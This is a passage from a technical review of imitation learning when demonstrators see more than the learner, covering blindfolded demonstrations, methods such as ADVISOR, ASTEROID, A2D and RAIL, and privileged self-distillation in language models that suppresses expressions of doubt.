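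Zisselman and colleagues kept the original images in the recordings, with the hole in view, because they wanted to change how the demonstrator behaved without limiting what the learner saw. The trained robot therefore doesn't need the masking software, and the method works with any behavioural cloning algorithm. The learner needs a memory, because a sensible search depends on what it has already tried.

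The researchers trained policies on square and star-shaped pegs and tested them on these and on two new shapes:

| | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Blindfolded demonstrations | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Blindfolding also raised success on the familiar shapes. Zisselman and colleagues attribute this to the robot having learned to keep trying, which makes it less sensitive to changes in lighting and small control errors. But the blindfolded demonstrations were also longer, so they contained more training data, and the peg experiment had no control for this.

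#### Mazes

A second experiment did include such a control. Twenty volunteers played a computer game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They played each maze twice, once seeing the whole maze and once seeing only a small circle around the mouse. The learner always saw the whole maze. The table shows how policies trained on 100 mazes scored on new ones, where reaching the cheese is worth 10 points.

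| Demonstrations | Number | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Whole maze visible, more demonstrations | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

More than doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations barely helped, even though the learner then had slightly more steps to train on than the blindfolded set contained. The extra demonstrations came from the same 100 mazes. Both kinds of policy did well in those mazes, but the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations did badly in new ones. When players see the whole maze, they take a route that suits only that maze, and a network can fit 100 such routes without learning how to plan one. Blindfolded players, who see only a small area, have to search, and the same way of searching can work in a maze the network has never seen.

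#### How the expert's knowledge affects the error

Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the cloned policy falls behind the best policy for each task, averaged over tasks. Leaving out constants, it is

R·H · ( E_expert + E_fit + √(I·A·log(A/δ) / m) + log(N·m/δ) / n )

- R is the largest total reward, and H is the number of steps.
- E_expert is how often the expert's action differs from the best action for that task.
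- E_fit is the share of demonstrated actions that the trained policy gets wrong.
- I is the mutual information between the task and the expert's internal picture of it, which measures how much the expert knows about which task this is.
- A is the number of possible actions, and N is the number of policies the learner can choose from.
- m is the number of demonstrated tasks, and n is the number of demonstrations of each.

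The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Blindfolding the expert reduces the third term, which grows with √(I/m). If there are ten equally common peg shapes, an expert who can see which one it is has I = ln 10, or about 2.3. If a mask shows only whether the shape belongs to one group of five or the other, I falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, ignoring what the expert learns while trying. This shrinks the third term by 45%, as much as demonstrating 3.3 times as many shapes would. More demonstrations of the same shapes don't reduce this term.

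The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing after the same history, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that training fits the demonstrations with limited error. It also assumes a finite number of actions and policies, so it applies to the maze but not directly to a robot arm that can move by any amount.

A blindfold may also increase E_expert. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this term can be zero when the reward depends only on eventual success, because a slow search then counts as optimal. This argument doesn't hold if the reward also depends on speed.

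The limit is too loose to predict the results. With the maze's 500 steps, it would be lower than the largest possible shortfall only if the terms in brackets added up to less than about 0.002. The limit suggests why hiding information might help, but the experiments provide stronger evidence.

### Two reasons to hide information

These studies all reduced what the demonstrator knew, but they started from different places:

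| Task | Usual demonstrator, compared with the learner | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Sees more | Sees about the same |
| Searching buildings | Knows more | Knows only slightly more |
| Booking patients | Knows more | Knows about the same |
| Pegs and mazes | Sees about the same | Sees less |

In the first three tasks, the change reduced the imitation gap by removing privileged information. This benefit should last however much data the engineer collects, because more data doesn't remove policy averaging.

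The peg and maze experiments had little privileged information to remove. The demonstrators did see finer detail than the learner, because the researchers shrank the learner's maze images from 512 to 64 pixels across and its peg images from 480 to 128. This difference may explain part of the gain. The rest probably came from letting the learner copy one way of searching instead of a different solution for every task.

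The obstacle example shows when this second benefit is worth having. Suppose both the person and the robot can see the obstacle, and it is there half the time. A perfect copy of the person averages 12 seconds, so hiding the obstacle from the person would slow the robot to 14. But suppose the robot will meet new kinds of obstacle and recognises only a fraction r of them. If it goes straight whenever it fails to recognise one, it averages

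35 − 23r seconds

The robot that always detours still averages 14, so hiding the obstacle from the person helps unless the robot recognises more than about 91% of new obstacles. As the demonstrations cover more kinds of obstacle, r should rise, and hiding the obstacle may start to slow the robot down.

The peg results fit this account. Zisselman and colleagues trained policies on two to five shapes, and the blindfold helped more when there were fewer shapes.

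### What hiding information costs

Blindfolded demonstrations take longer. Across five peg shapes, they averaged about 149 steps instead of 72, or roughly 15 seconds instead of 7. The increase ranged from about 20% for one shape to over 180% for another. In the maze, the average rose from 29 steps to 52.

A robot trained on blindfolded demonstrations may also copy their slowness, trying several angles even when its cameras show the right one. Zisselman and colleagues report how often their policies succeeded but not how long they took, so we can't tell from their results how much time the extra searching adds.

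Hiding too much can make the demonstrations fail. In another test with the square and the star, the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's whole image instead of covering the hole. They collected 400 demonstrations at each noise level:

| Maximum noise | Demonstrators' success | Learner, square | Learner, star | Learner, plus (new) | Learner, ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
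| None | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

Moderate noise helped a great deal, so the benefit doesn't depend on hiding exactly the right information from the demonstrators. At the highest noise level, the demonstrators failed in 42% of attempts, and the learner did worse on both familiar shapes than after ordinary training.

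The demonstrators moved the arm through a wider spread of angles as the noise increased, so more varied movement alone doesn't make better demonstrations. The spread was widest when only the hole was covered, and those demonstrators succeeded every time. They could still see the peg and the board, whereas the noise obscured everything.

The human evidence comes from few people and simple tasks. One operator drove the box-pushing robot, and Zisselman and colleagues operated the robot arm themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. The maze result depends less on any one person because it came from 20 volunteers, but a maze seen from above is much simpler than most robot tasks.

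### Choosing a view when collecting data

Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots* advises that the demonstrator should be able to do the task using only the camera images. An engineer can test this before recording anything. If a practised operator can't do the task from the images, the robot may not be able to either, unless another sensor supplies the missing information. In that case, moving or adding a camera is better than collecting demonstrations from someone who is guessing.

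Passing this test doesn't prove that the images are enough for the robot, because a person remembers what they saw earlier and may be watching a sharper picture. The test would be stricter if the operator saw the same small images as the policy, and stricter still if they couldn't look around the scene before starting. Operators can also learn hidden facts from repetition. Zisselman and colleagues varied the arm's starting position so that demonstrators couldn't memorise the angle of the hole.

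If the operator can do the task from the camera feed, the next step is to record a few demonstrations with each view. If the operator acts the same way with both, the extra information isn't affecting their choices and they can use the more comfortable view. If they look around or take a different route when using the camera feed, the studies support using it for the full dataset.

A camera feed isn't always practical, for example when a person guides the arm by hand. The operator can instead follow a rule, such as making the robot look at an object before reaching for it. This worked in the Maniformer block-grasping experiment described in the first section. Operators who can't see the whole workspace may also need a second person ready to stop the robot.

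Hiding something from the demonstrator that the robot can observe is a more specialised choice. It makes most sense when the robot will face many variations of a task, the demonstrations cover only a few, and a slower search is acceptable. The mask should cover what changes between variations and leave the rest of the scene visible.

In either case, it is worth saving everything the robot's sensors record, along with a note of what the demonstrator could see. An engineer can hide part of a recording from the learner later, but can't recover what the system never saved. The note helps anyone who later tries to infer the demonstrator's goals from the recordings.

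For programs that generate demonstrations, *Racing the Clock* suggests letting the planner use what the learner can perceive or learn from data, and withholding what the learner could discover only by acting. The paper presents this as a rule of thumb and doesn't test it on other tasks.

When it is unclear which view demonstrators should have, a small pilot can settle the question. The engineer collects a batch of demonstrations with each view, trains a policy on each batch and compares how well the policies do the task. If both batches get the same amount of operator time, rather than the same number of demonstrations, the comparison also accounts for operators working more slowly with one of the views.

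## Which training methods help when the expert sees more?

Engineers often can't change what the demonstrator sees, because the demonstrations are already recorded or the expert is a finished program. The best training method then depends on what else the engineer can use. If there is a reward signal, the learner can find out for itself where copying goes wrong. If the engineer can retrain the expert, the expert can learn to behave in ways the learner can copy. Without either, the engineer has to supply some of the missing knowledge by hand.

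### When the learner can earn rewards

Training first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning can leave an agent with habits to unlearn, as in Poisoned Doors. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, mixes the two throughout training and sets the balance separately for each situation:

1. An auxiliary policy, which receives the same observations as the learner, trains only to copy the expert.
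2. In each training situation, the algorithm measures the distance d between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's.
3. It turns this distance into a weight, w = exp(−αd), where the engineer chooses α.
4. The learner trains on w times the imitation loss plus (1 − w) times the reinforcement learning loss.

If the auxiliary policy can predict the expert's action, the learner can presumably copy that action too, so the imitation weight w is close to 1. If the auxiliary policy can't predict it, the expert is probably using information the learner can't see, and the learner relies on rewards.

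The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the weight is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action, raised to the power α. In the obstacle example with p = 0.5, this probability is 1/2, so with α = 4 the weight is 1/16. The robot then learns mostly from rewards and can learn to detour every time. In TigerDoor, the weight is also 1/16 before the agent listens. Afterwards, the auxiliary policy can predict which door the expert will open, and the weight rises towards 1. The agent has to discover listening through rewards, but it can then copy the expert's choice of door.

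ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors, the best possible score for an agent without the expert's extra information, while the other approaches scored zero or less. ADVISOR probably learned the code by imitation. The code never changes, so the auxiliary policy can predict the digits if the expert enters them whenever the agent has chosen the first door.

The table shows scores on four other tasks. The first two are success rates in simulated homes, and the last two are average rewards (maximum 1) for crossing a grid with rivers of lava.

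| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both, without adaptive weights | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a known point | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Find an object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |
| Cross the lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Cross the lava, with an expert that acts randomly near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

ADVISOR learned to find objects faster than reinforcement learning. After a tenth of the training, its success rate was 22.7%, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning, but by the end reinforcement learning was slightly ahead. The last row shows that the weight also protects the learner from an expert whose advice is unpredictable for other reasons.

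The weight can mislead when the expert's usual action is wrong for the learner. Suppose the obstacle is there in 10% of runs, so a robot without the sensor should always detour. With α = 4, the weight is 0.0001 when the obstacle is there but 0.66 when the way is clear. In the 90% of runs when the way is clear, the robot therefore trains mostly to copy the expert's decision to go straight. Weihs and colleagues mention that the algorithm could instead use the largest distance among all the states that look the same to the learner. This would make the weight 0.0001 in both cases, but the algorithm would need to know which states look the same.

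#### Explorers and followers

ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), by Walsman and colleagues, also combines an expert's advice with rewards. It trains two policies, whereas ADVISOR trains one and changes the balance between two losses. ELF's follower learns from the expert's advice, and its explorer uses rewards to reach situations where following that advice works well. In TigerDoor, the expert's advice is much more useful after listening, and listening carries only a small penalty, so the rewards favor an explorer that listens before the follower takes over.

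Walsman and colleagues report that ELF outperformed a variety of strong baselines in grid worlds and in ViZDoom, a set of tasks built on the video game *Doom*. Like ADVISOR, it needs rewards and an expert that can advise the learner during training. Its explorer also has to come across the useful search at least occasionally.

#### Judging actions instead of choosing them

Privileged information can help even if no expert uses it to act. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR), which trains a value network that receives the full state, while the policy receives only its own history. The value network estimates each recorded action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average action in that state. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high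 advantage.

Suppose the recordings show a robot choosing its route at random when the probability of an obstacle is p = 0.5. Detouring saves 23 seconds compared with the average for that state if the obstacle is there, and going straight saves 2 seconds if the way is clear. If training weights each recorded action by exp(advantage/10), where the advantage is the number of seconds saved, the new policy detours 89% of the time, although it can't see the obstacle. The policy that copied the informed person detoured only 50% of the time.

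AAWR can't learn a search that never appears in its data. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a peg-insertion task and found that its performance depended heavily on how good and varied the recordings it trained on were.

### Learning to search from an expert that never searches

Poddar and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes learn to search without reinforcement learning, even from an expert that always knows the answer. Their method, ASTEROID, appeared in October 2026. Like DAgger, it trains on situations that the learner got into:

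1. A first student learns from the expert's demonstrations in the ordinary way.
2. The student attempts the task, and the system records what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
3. The expert does the same task with the same hidden fact.
4. The student trains to produce the expert's whole sequence of actions, given the record of its own attempts.
5. The cycle repeats, with more of the student's own attempts in the record each time.

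Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors and stays there between attempts. An ordinary clone picks a door at random every time, so it needs three attempts on average. The ASTEROID student also starts at random. But in the training data, when the record shows that the first door was wrong, the expert always opens one of the other two. The student learns to choose between those, and if the second is wrong too, it opens the third. It needs two attempts on average.

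The student still averages policies here, but only over the doors it hasn't ruled out. This amounts to posterior sampling, which means picking one of the remaining possibilities at random, weighted by its probability, and acting as if it were true. Poddar and colleagues prove that the student's shortfall compared with exact posterior sampling grows at most linearly with the number of attempts. If a learner trains on a fixed set of histories instead of its own, the shortfall can grow with the square of the number of attempts.

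In tasks where the hidden state changes during an attempt, the expert takes over from wherever the student is. The student learns to continue the expert's path for several steps, which discourages it from hesitating between two guesses.

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID on 11 tasks, against methods that included ADVISOR and AAWR. It did better than the practical alternatives within the same number of attempts, and in the robot-arm simulations it needed about 100 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning. It also worked on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube with its cameras off. The robot tried one place after another and used its gripper's position to tell whether it had caught anything. Its success rate was 40% higher than an ordinary clone's, although there were only ten trials.

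These results make ASTEROID a better first choice than ADVISOR or ELF when the expert's actions are enough to reveal the hidden fact. For example, reaching for the cube in the wrong place is harmless and rules that place out. In TigerDoor, however, the student still wouldn't learn to listen, and it could learn from choosing the wrong door only if it survived the tiger. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the student's exploration may be unsafe. If the expert never takes the actions needed to search, the learner still needs rewards or some other way to learn them.

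### When the expert can be retrained

An expert program can learn to give better demonstrations. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, call their method adaptive asymmetric DAgger, or A2D. It repeats three steps:

1. The trainee acts in a simulator, at first sharing control with the expert.
2. The trainee trains to copy the expert in the situations that come up.
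3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the expert to increase the reward that the trainee earns.

In the obstacle example with p = 0.5, suppose the expert always detours, even when it can see that the way is clear. Its average time rises from 12 seconds to 14, but its trainee's falls from 24.5 to 14. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the expert not to do this because it makes the expert slower, while A2D trains it to because it makes the trainee faster.

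According to Warrington and colleagues, changing the expert is unnecessary when the trainee can exactly reproduce every optimal expert from its own observations. Under this condition, which they call identifiability, imitation leads to the best policy for the trainee. If any difference between expert and trainee remains, however small, the trainee's reward can be arbitrarily low, so A2D changes the expert until the difference disappears.

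The tests of A2D used two grid worlds in which each move gives a reward of -2, reaching the goal gives 20 and hitting a hazard gives -100. In Frozen Lake, only the expert can see a patch of weak ice. In this version of Tiger Door, a button reveals where the goal is.

| Average reward | Informed expert | Trainee that copies it | Best possible for the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
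| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

In Tiger Door, the expert reaches the goal in seven moves. The trainee also takes seven moves but ends up at the tiger half the time, so its average score is −54. To do better, it only needed to press the button first, which takes two more moves.

A2D reliably found the best policy for the trainee in both worlds. Reinforcement learning with the trainee's observations didn't find a good one with the same amount of practice. But A2D needs rewards, a simulator that supplies both views, and an expert that the engineer can change. Weihs and colleagues couldn't use it in their experiments because their experts were fixed shortest-path programs.

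#### RAIL

Later methods build the restriction into the expert from the start. Student-Informed Teacher Training (SITT), from 2025, reduces the teacher's reward when the student can't match its actions. The engineer has to tune the size of this penalty for each task. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (November 2026) leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the teacher's policy can use.

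RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning) trains two encoder networks, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. Each encoder turns observations into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the two embeddings of the same state should be nearly identical. A single policy trains on the teacher's embeddings and later acts on the student's, so the student never has to learn by imitation.

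The encoders train on a matching task. Given the teacher's embedding zᵢᵀ of one state and the student's embeddings zⱼˢ of a whole batch, the task is to pick the student embedding that belongs to the same state. The loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢᵀ · zᵢˢ / τ) / Σ_j exp(zᵢᵀ · zⱼˢ / τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. The same loss applies in the other direction. A fact that only the teacher can see doesn't help with the matching, so the encoders have no reason to keep it. A second loss pulls each pair closer together, and a third discourages changes to the encoders that would disturb the policy.

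Reinforcement learning trains the policy but does not update the encoders. If it did, the encoders would learn to pass on whatever helps the teacher, including privileged information.

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each:

- **Corners:** The agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which.
- **TunnelVision:** The agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it.
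- **CollectHealth:** The agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they all are, while the student has a forward-facing camera.
- **QuarterCheetah:** A two-legged robot runs as fast as it can. The teacher has its joint readings, and the student sees only the right half of each camera image.

| Student's score | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | SITT | RAIL | Reinforcement learning from the student's view |
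|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |
| QuarterCheetah (total reward) | −268 | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

A method called COSIL, which rewards the student for staying close to an informed teacher, did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all four tasks. It scored 0% on TunnelVision.

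Two further tests support the explanation that privileged information caused the failures. When the researchers gave the students the missing information, all the older methods matched or came close to their teachers. When they let reinforcement learning alter RAIL's encoders, the student's success rate fell to 28% on Corners and 18% on TunnelVision, although the teacher still succeeded almost every time on both.

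The Corners teacher loses its privileged information. When the researchers trained a network to guess the target corner from the teacher's embeddings, it was right 25.4% of the time, which is about chance. The teacher therefore has to try the corners one after another. A fully informed agent needs 4 moves to reach the target, while the shortest tour takes 16 on average. Both count as complete success under the 60-move limit, so the table doesn't show the teacher's extra moves.

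Reinforcement learning from the student's view also solved the two grid worlds, so RAIL's advantage was in the tasks with camera images. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL took about four hours to train, compared with seven for reinforcement learning from images. The encoders can also be reused. After the researchers changed which objects earned a reward in a version of CollectHealth, they trained a new policy using only the teacher's view. The student succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 84% when they retrained everything.

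RAIL needs a reward signal, a teacher it can train, and both the teacher's and the student's views of the same moments. Mammadov and colleagues didn't test it on real robots or compare it with A2D, and they give no guarantee that the student can reproduce the resulting policy. The shared embeddings leave out anything that only the student can see, so RAIL could fail to use a helpful sensor that the teacher lacks.

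RAIL is the more practical starting point when the student uses images and the engineer controls the teacher's training. Neither RAIL nor A2D can retrain a person, but an engineer can sometimes get a similar result by hiding part of what the person sees.

### When the expert is fixed and there are no rewards

Without rewards, an expert's recordings can't show the learner how costly a mistake would be or whether a search is worth its cost. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, have the engineer supply this information as a prior. Their method, BIG, has three phases:

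1. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning estimates the expert's reward function, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden fact.
2. The engineer specifies which situations count as exploration and roughly how costly they are.
3. The learner practises in a simulator to find the best policy for this combined reward, given its uncertainty about the hidden fact.

The first phase guards against inferring false preferences, like the dislike of tiles described earlier. In one test, the expert preferred a route that was usually unavailable, so the recordings mostly showed the expert taking a worse one. A learner that ignored the hidden fact inferred a poor reward function, while one that took it into account did as well as a learner trained on the true rewards.

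The other two phases make searching possible. In the version of the tiger problem that Vuorio and colleagues use, the reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. If we ignore the discount for delay, a copy of the informed expert opens a door at random and averages −45, while an agent that can hear perfectly gets 9 by listening first.

The prior doesn't have to be very accurate here, because listening once is better than guessing as long as the penalty for listening is less than 55. But that threshold depends on the penalty for meeting the tiger being 100, which the engineer also had to specify because the expert never meets the tiger. If the engineer thought the tiger's penalty was only 12, a random choice would average −1, and listening would be worthwhile only if its penalty were less than 11.

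In the experiments, hearing could be unreliable, so the agent sometimes had to listen more than once. Reducing the apparent penalty for exploring made the agent listen more and succeed more often. If listening seemed as rewarding as the gold, the agent listened forever. In a larger grid world with images, a middle range of settings led to about as much exploration as a handwritten reward function.

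BIG requires a simulator and a list of safe ways to explore. Its experiments also gave the learner the exact rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden fact, which a real robot would have to learn. ASTEROID needs no prior when the learner can search by trying the expert's own actions, but it doesn't replace BIG for searches that the expert never performs.

#### When the two views rarely coexist

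Most of these methods need many recordings of the same moments in both views. That may be impractical if the expert's sensors are expensive, like the scanners in the medical example from the first section. Cai and colleagues use importance weighting with rejection (IWRE) to address this problem.

IWRE begins with an imperfect auxiliary policy that acts on the expert's kind of observation. While this policy runs, the system records both views. A network then learns to tell the auxiliary policy's behaviour from the expert's, using the expert's view. If it outputs a probability D that a recorded action came from the auxiliary policy, that action gets the weight

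(1 − D) / D

An action that is four times as common in the expert's data as in the auxiliary policy's has D = 0.2 and a weight of 4. The learner then practises using its own observations, and a second network rewards it for behaving like the heavily weighted examples.

Weights can't correct for situations that the auxiliary policy never reached, because there is no data from them to weight. IWRE therefore trains another model to recognise when the weights are unreliable, which is the "rejection" in its name. In those cases, the learner can request the expert's view, within a limited budget.

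In simulated control tasks and Atari games, IWRE (2021) did significantly better than earlier imitation methods despite limited access to the expert's view. But it relies on the assumption from the first section that both views identify the state completely, so it can't fill in missing information. ASTEROID and RAIL don't replace it when paired observations are scarce, because both need many of them.

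#### When no policy can match the expert

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, consider any learner that can't reproduce the expert, whether because of its sensors or its body. The learner has to make some mistakes, so it needs practice to find out which ones lead to further trouble. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward function under which the expert looks much better than the learner and training the learner to do better under that reward. The aim is

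min over π of max over r of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ]

where J is the total reward, π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. The engineer chooses which reward functions r to allow.

That choice matters a lot when information is missing. Suppose p = 0.5 in the obstacle example, and r can give any value from 0 to 1 to each combination of obstacle and route. One such reward function gives 1 for detouring round an obstacle or going straight when the way is clear, and 0 otherwise. The person always earns 1. A robot without the sensor averages ½ however often it detours, so it falls short by ½, and no other allowed reward function makes that gap larger. GUITAR would therefore rate the safe route no better than going straight. If the engineer allowed only reward functions that penalise collisions, a robot that always detoured would earn as much as the person.

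Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result showing how hard the general problem can be. In the worst case, a learner may need about as many queries as there are candidate policies, which can be up to 2^H for a task with H steps. For 40 steps, that is about a trillion. GUITAR avoids this under an extra condition, which is that the learner's policies can achieve most of the improvement available in the states the expert visits. With unlimited expert data, its shortfall is then at most

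H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n)

The first term measures how far the learner fails to meet this condition, and practice does not reduce it. Better policy training reduces ε in the second term. The third term shrinks as the number of rounds, n, increases. In that term, |R| is the number of allowed reward functions.

GUITAR also changes the states from which the learner starts practising. Earlier methods saved time by starting from states in the expert's demonstrations, but this can waste effort if the learner can't reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from halfway without being able to get halfway. Starting from states in the robot's own clumsy attempts may be more useful, because the robot can reach them.

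In one test, a barrier blocked a four-legged robot from following the expert's route through a maze. In others, the learner's body or surroundings behaved differently from the expert's. Starting training from states the learner could reach led to better policies than starting from the expert's own states. These experiments restricted movement rather than information, so they are only indirect evidence about observability mismatch. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

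The table lists what each method needs besides the expert's demonstrations or advice, and where it is most likely to fail.

| Method | Requirement | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | Rewards, and usually an expert that can answer during training | Rewards don't lead the learner to the right search, or the expert's usual action is wrong for the learner |
| ELF Distillation | Rewards and an expert that can advise during training | The explorer never comes across a useful search |
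| AAWR | Rewards and the full state during training, but no expert | The recordings lack the useful actions |
| ASTEROID | An expert that can act in the learner's training tasks, and feedback on the learner's attempts | The useful search isn't something the expert ever does, or a wrong guess is dangerous |
| A2D | Rewards, a simulator with both views and an adjustable expert | The expert is a person or a fixed program |
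| RAIL | Rewards, paired views and a teacher that the engineer can train | The student needs information that only it can see, or the teacher is fixed |
| BIG | A simulator, and a prior on the cost and location of safe exploration | The prior is badly wrong, or the learner can't infer the hidden fact |
| IWRE | An auxiliary policy and limited access to the expert's view | The learner's view doesn't identify the state |
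| GUITAR | A simulator that can start from chosen states, and a suitable set of reward functions | The reward functions allowed don't distinguish costly mistakes from harmless ones |

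## Does the same problem arise in language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the model's observation is the text so far, which consists of the question and whatever the model has already written. The people and programs that supply its training text often have more information than that. In privileged self-distillation, engineers create this difference on purpose by showing one copy of a model the solution to a problem and having it teach another copy that doesn't see the solution.

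### One model as teacher and student

The training loop has three steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, reads the problem, a reference solution and the student's answer. It doesn't write an answer of its own. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every token that could come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

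Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here x is the problem, c is the solution, and y_<t is the part of the student's answer before token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both policies have the same weights, θ, but training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets.

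According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the method needs no larger model as a teacher and gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer. The teacher also gives feedback on situations the student itself reached, as in DAgger.

Suppose the student is halfway through a problem, and its method is equally likely to be right or wrong. It would do well to write "wait" and check. In an invented example, a teacher that has seen the solution gives "wait" a probability of 1% if the method is right and 40% if it is wrong. Ordinary policy averaging would give the student 20.5%. The formula above puts the student's policy first in the divergence, which leads to a geometric average instead:

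q(v) ∝ exp( E_c[ log π(v | c) ] )

If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the student writes "wait" only 7.6% of the time. Some versions of the method swap the two policies in the divergence, which restores the ordinary average.

### Losing "wait" and "maybe"

Kim and colleagues measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and 100 maths problems that it solved at most half the time. They counted how often the model used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

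| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written while seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, because the rate also fell, from about 14 uncertainty words per thousand tokens without the solution to fewer than five with it.

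The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of the model on its own correct answers, one on 800 answers written with the full solution in view and the other on 800 written without it. The table shows both versions' scores on four sets of competition problems.

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| After answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
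| After answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Both training sets contained only correct answers, so wrong answers can't explain the damage. Checking a doubtful step is a way of gathering information, and a writer who has the solution doesn't need to do it, just as the TigerDoor expert doesn't need to listen. But the answers written with access to the solution were about six times shorter, so the model may simply have learned to stop working too soon.

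To test whether losing the uncertainty words itself lowered scores, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during reinforcement learning, even in correct answers. The model's scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt can do harm, but the penalty also made the answers shorter, which may explain part of the drop.

The complete training loop also hurt this model. When the teacher saw full solutions, the student's AIME24 score fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7 to 56.0. The damage was greater when the researchers kept updating the teacher to follow the student, because a more confident student then produced a more confident teacher.

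### Why it works in chemistry and tool use

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) got much better results with SDPO, a version described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO's teacher sees feedback, such as the error message from running the student's code, or a correct answer that the student wrote earlier. SDPO scored 48.8% on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also did better on tool use and on questions in chemistry and other sciences. Its answers were much shorter and contained fewer uncertainty words, so losing those words doesn't always hurt performance.

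Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning the range of problems the model has to handle. Someone who has met a type of problem many times gains little from stopping to doubt the method. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types as the training questions. The programming test used the same 131 problems as the training, with extra checks on the code. In the maths experiments, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and then faced new ones.

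They tested this explanation by training on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made its answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind that of ordinary reinforcement learning. On new problems, SDPO did worst when trained on the fewest problems, and it scored below the original model even after training on the full set. SDPO therefore seems to speed up progress on familiar problems in a way that harms performance on unfamiliar ones.

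Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions and sees their results, are more favourable. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained models to plan trips and serve shop customers. The privileged information was a record of what a stronger model had done, without its reasoning. Their main method, π-Distill, also trains the teacher, which tries to maximise

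E[reward] − β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The second term penalises the teacher for actions to which the student assigns low probability. Meanwhile, the student trains on the teacher's attempts. This setup resembles the retrained experts in the previous section, except that the teacher and student share weights.

π-Distill outperformed the usual recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe included the stronger model's full reasoning. Plain self-distillation combined with rewards did so in some cases.

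One likely reason is that the student can obtain the information in the record for itself. If the record shows the stronger model looking up a customer's account number from an email address, the student can make the same lookup. The stronger model also had to do the task without being given a solution, so its actions include the necessary searches.

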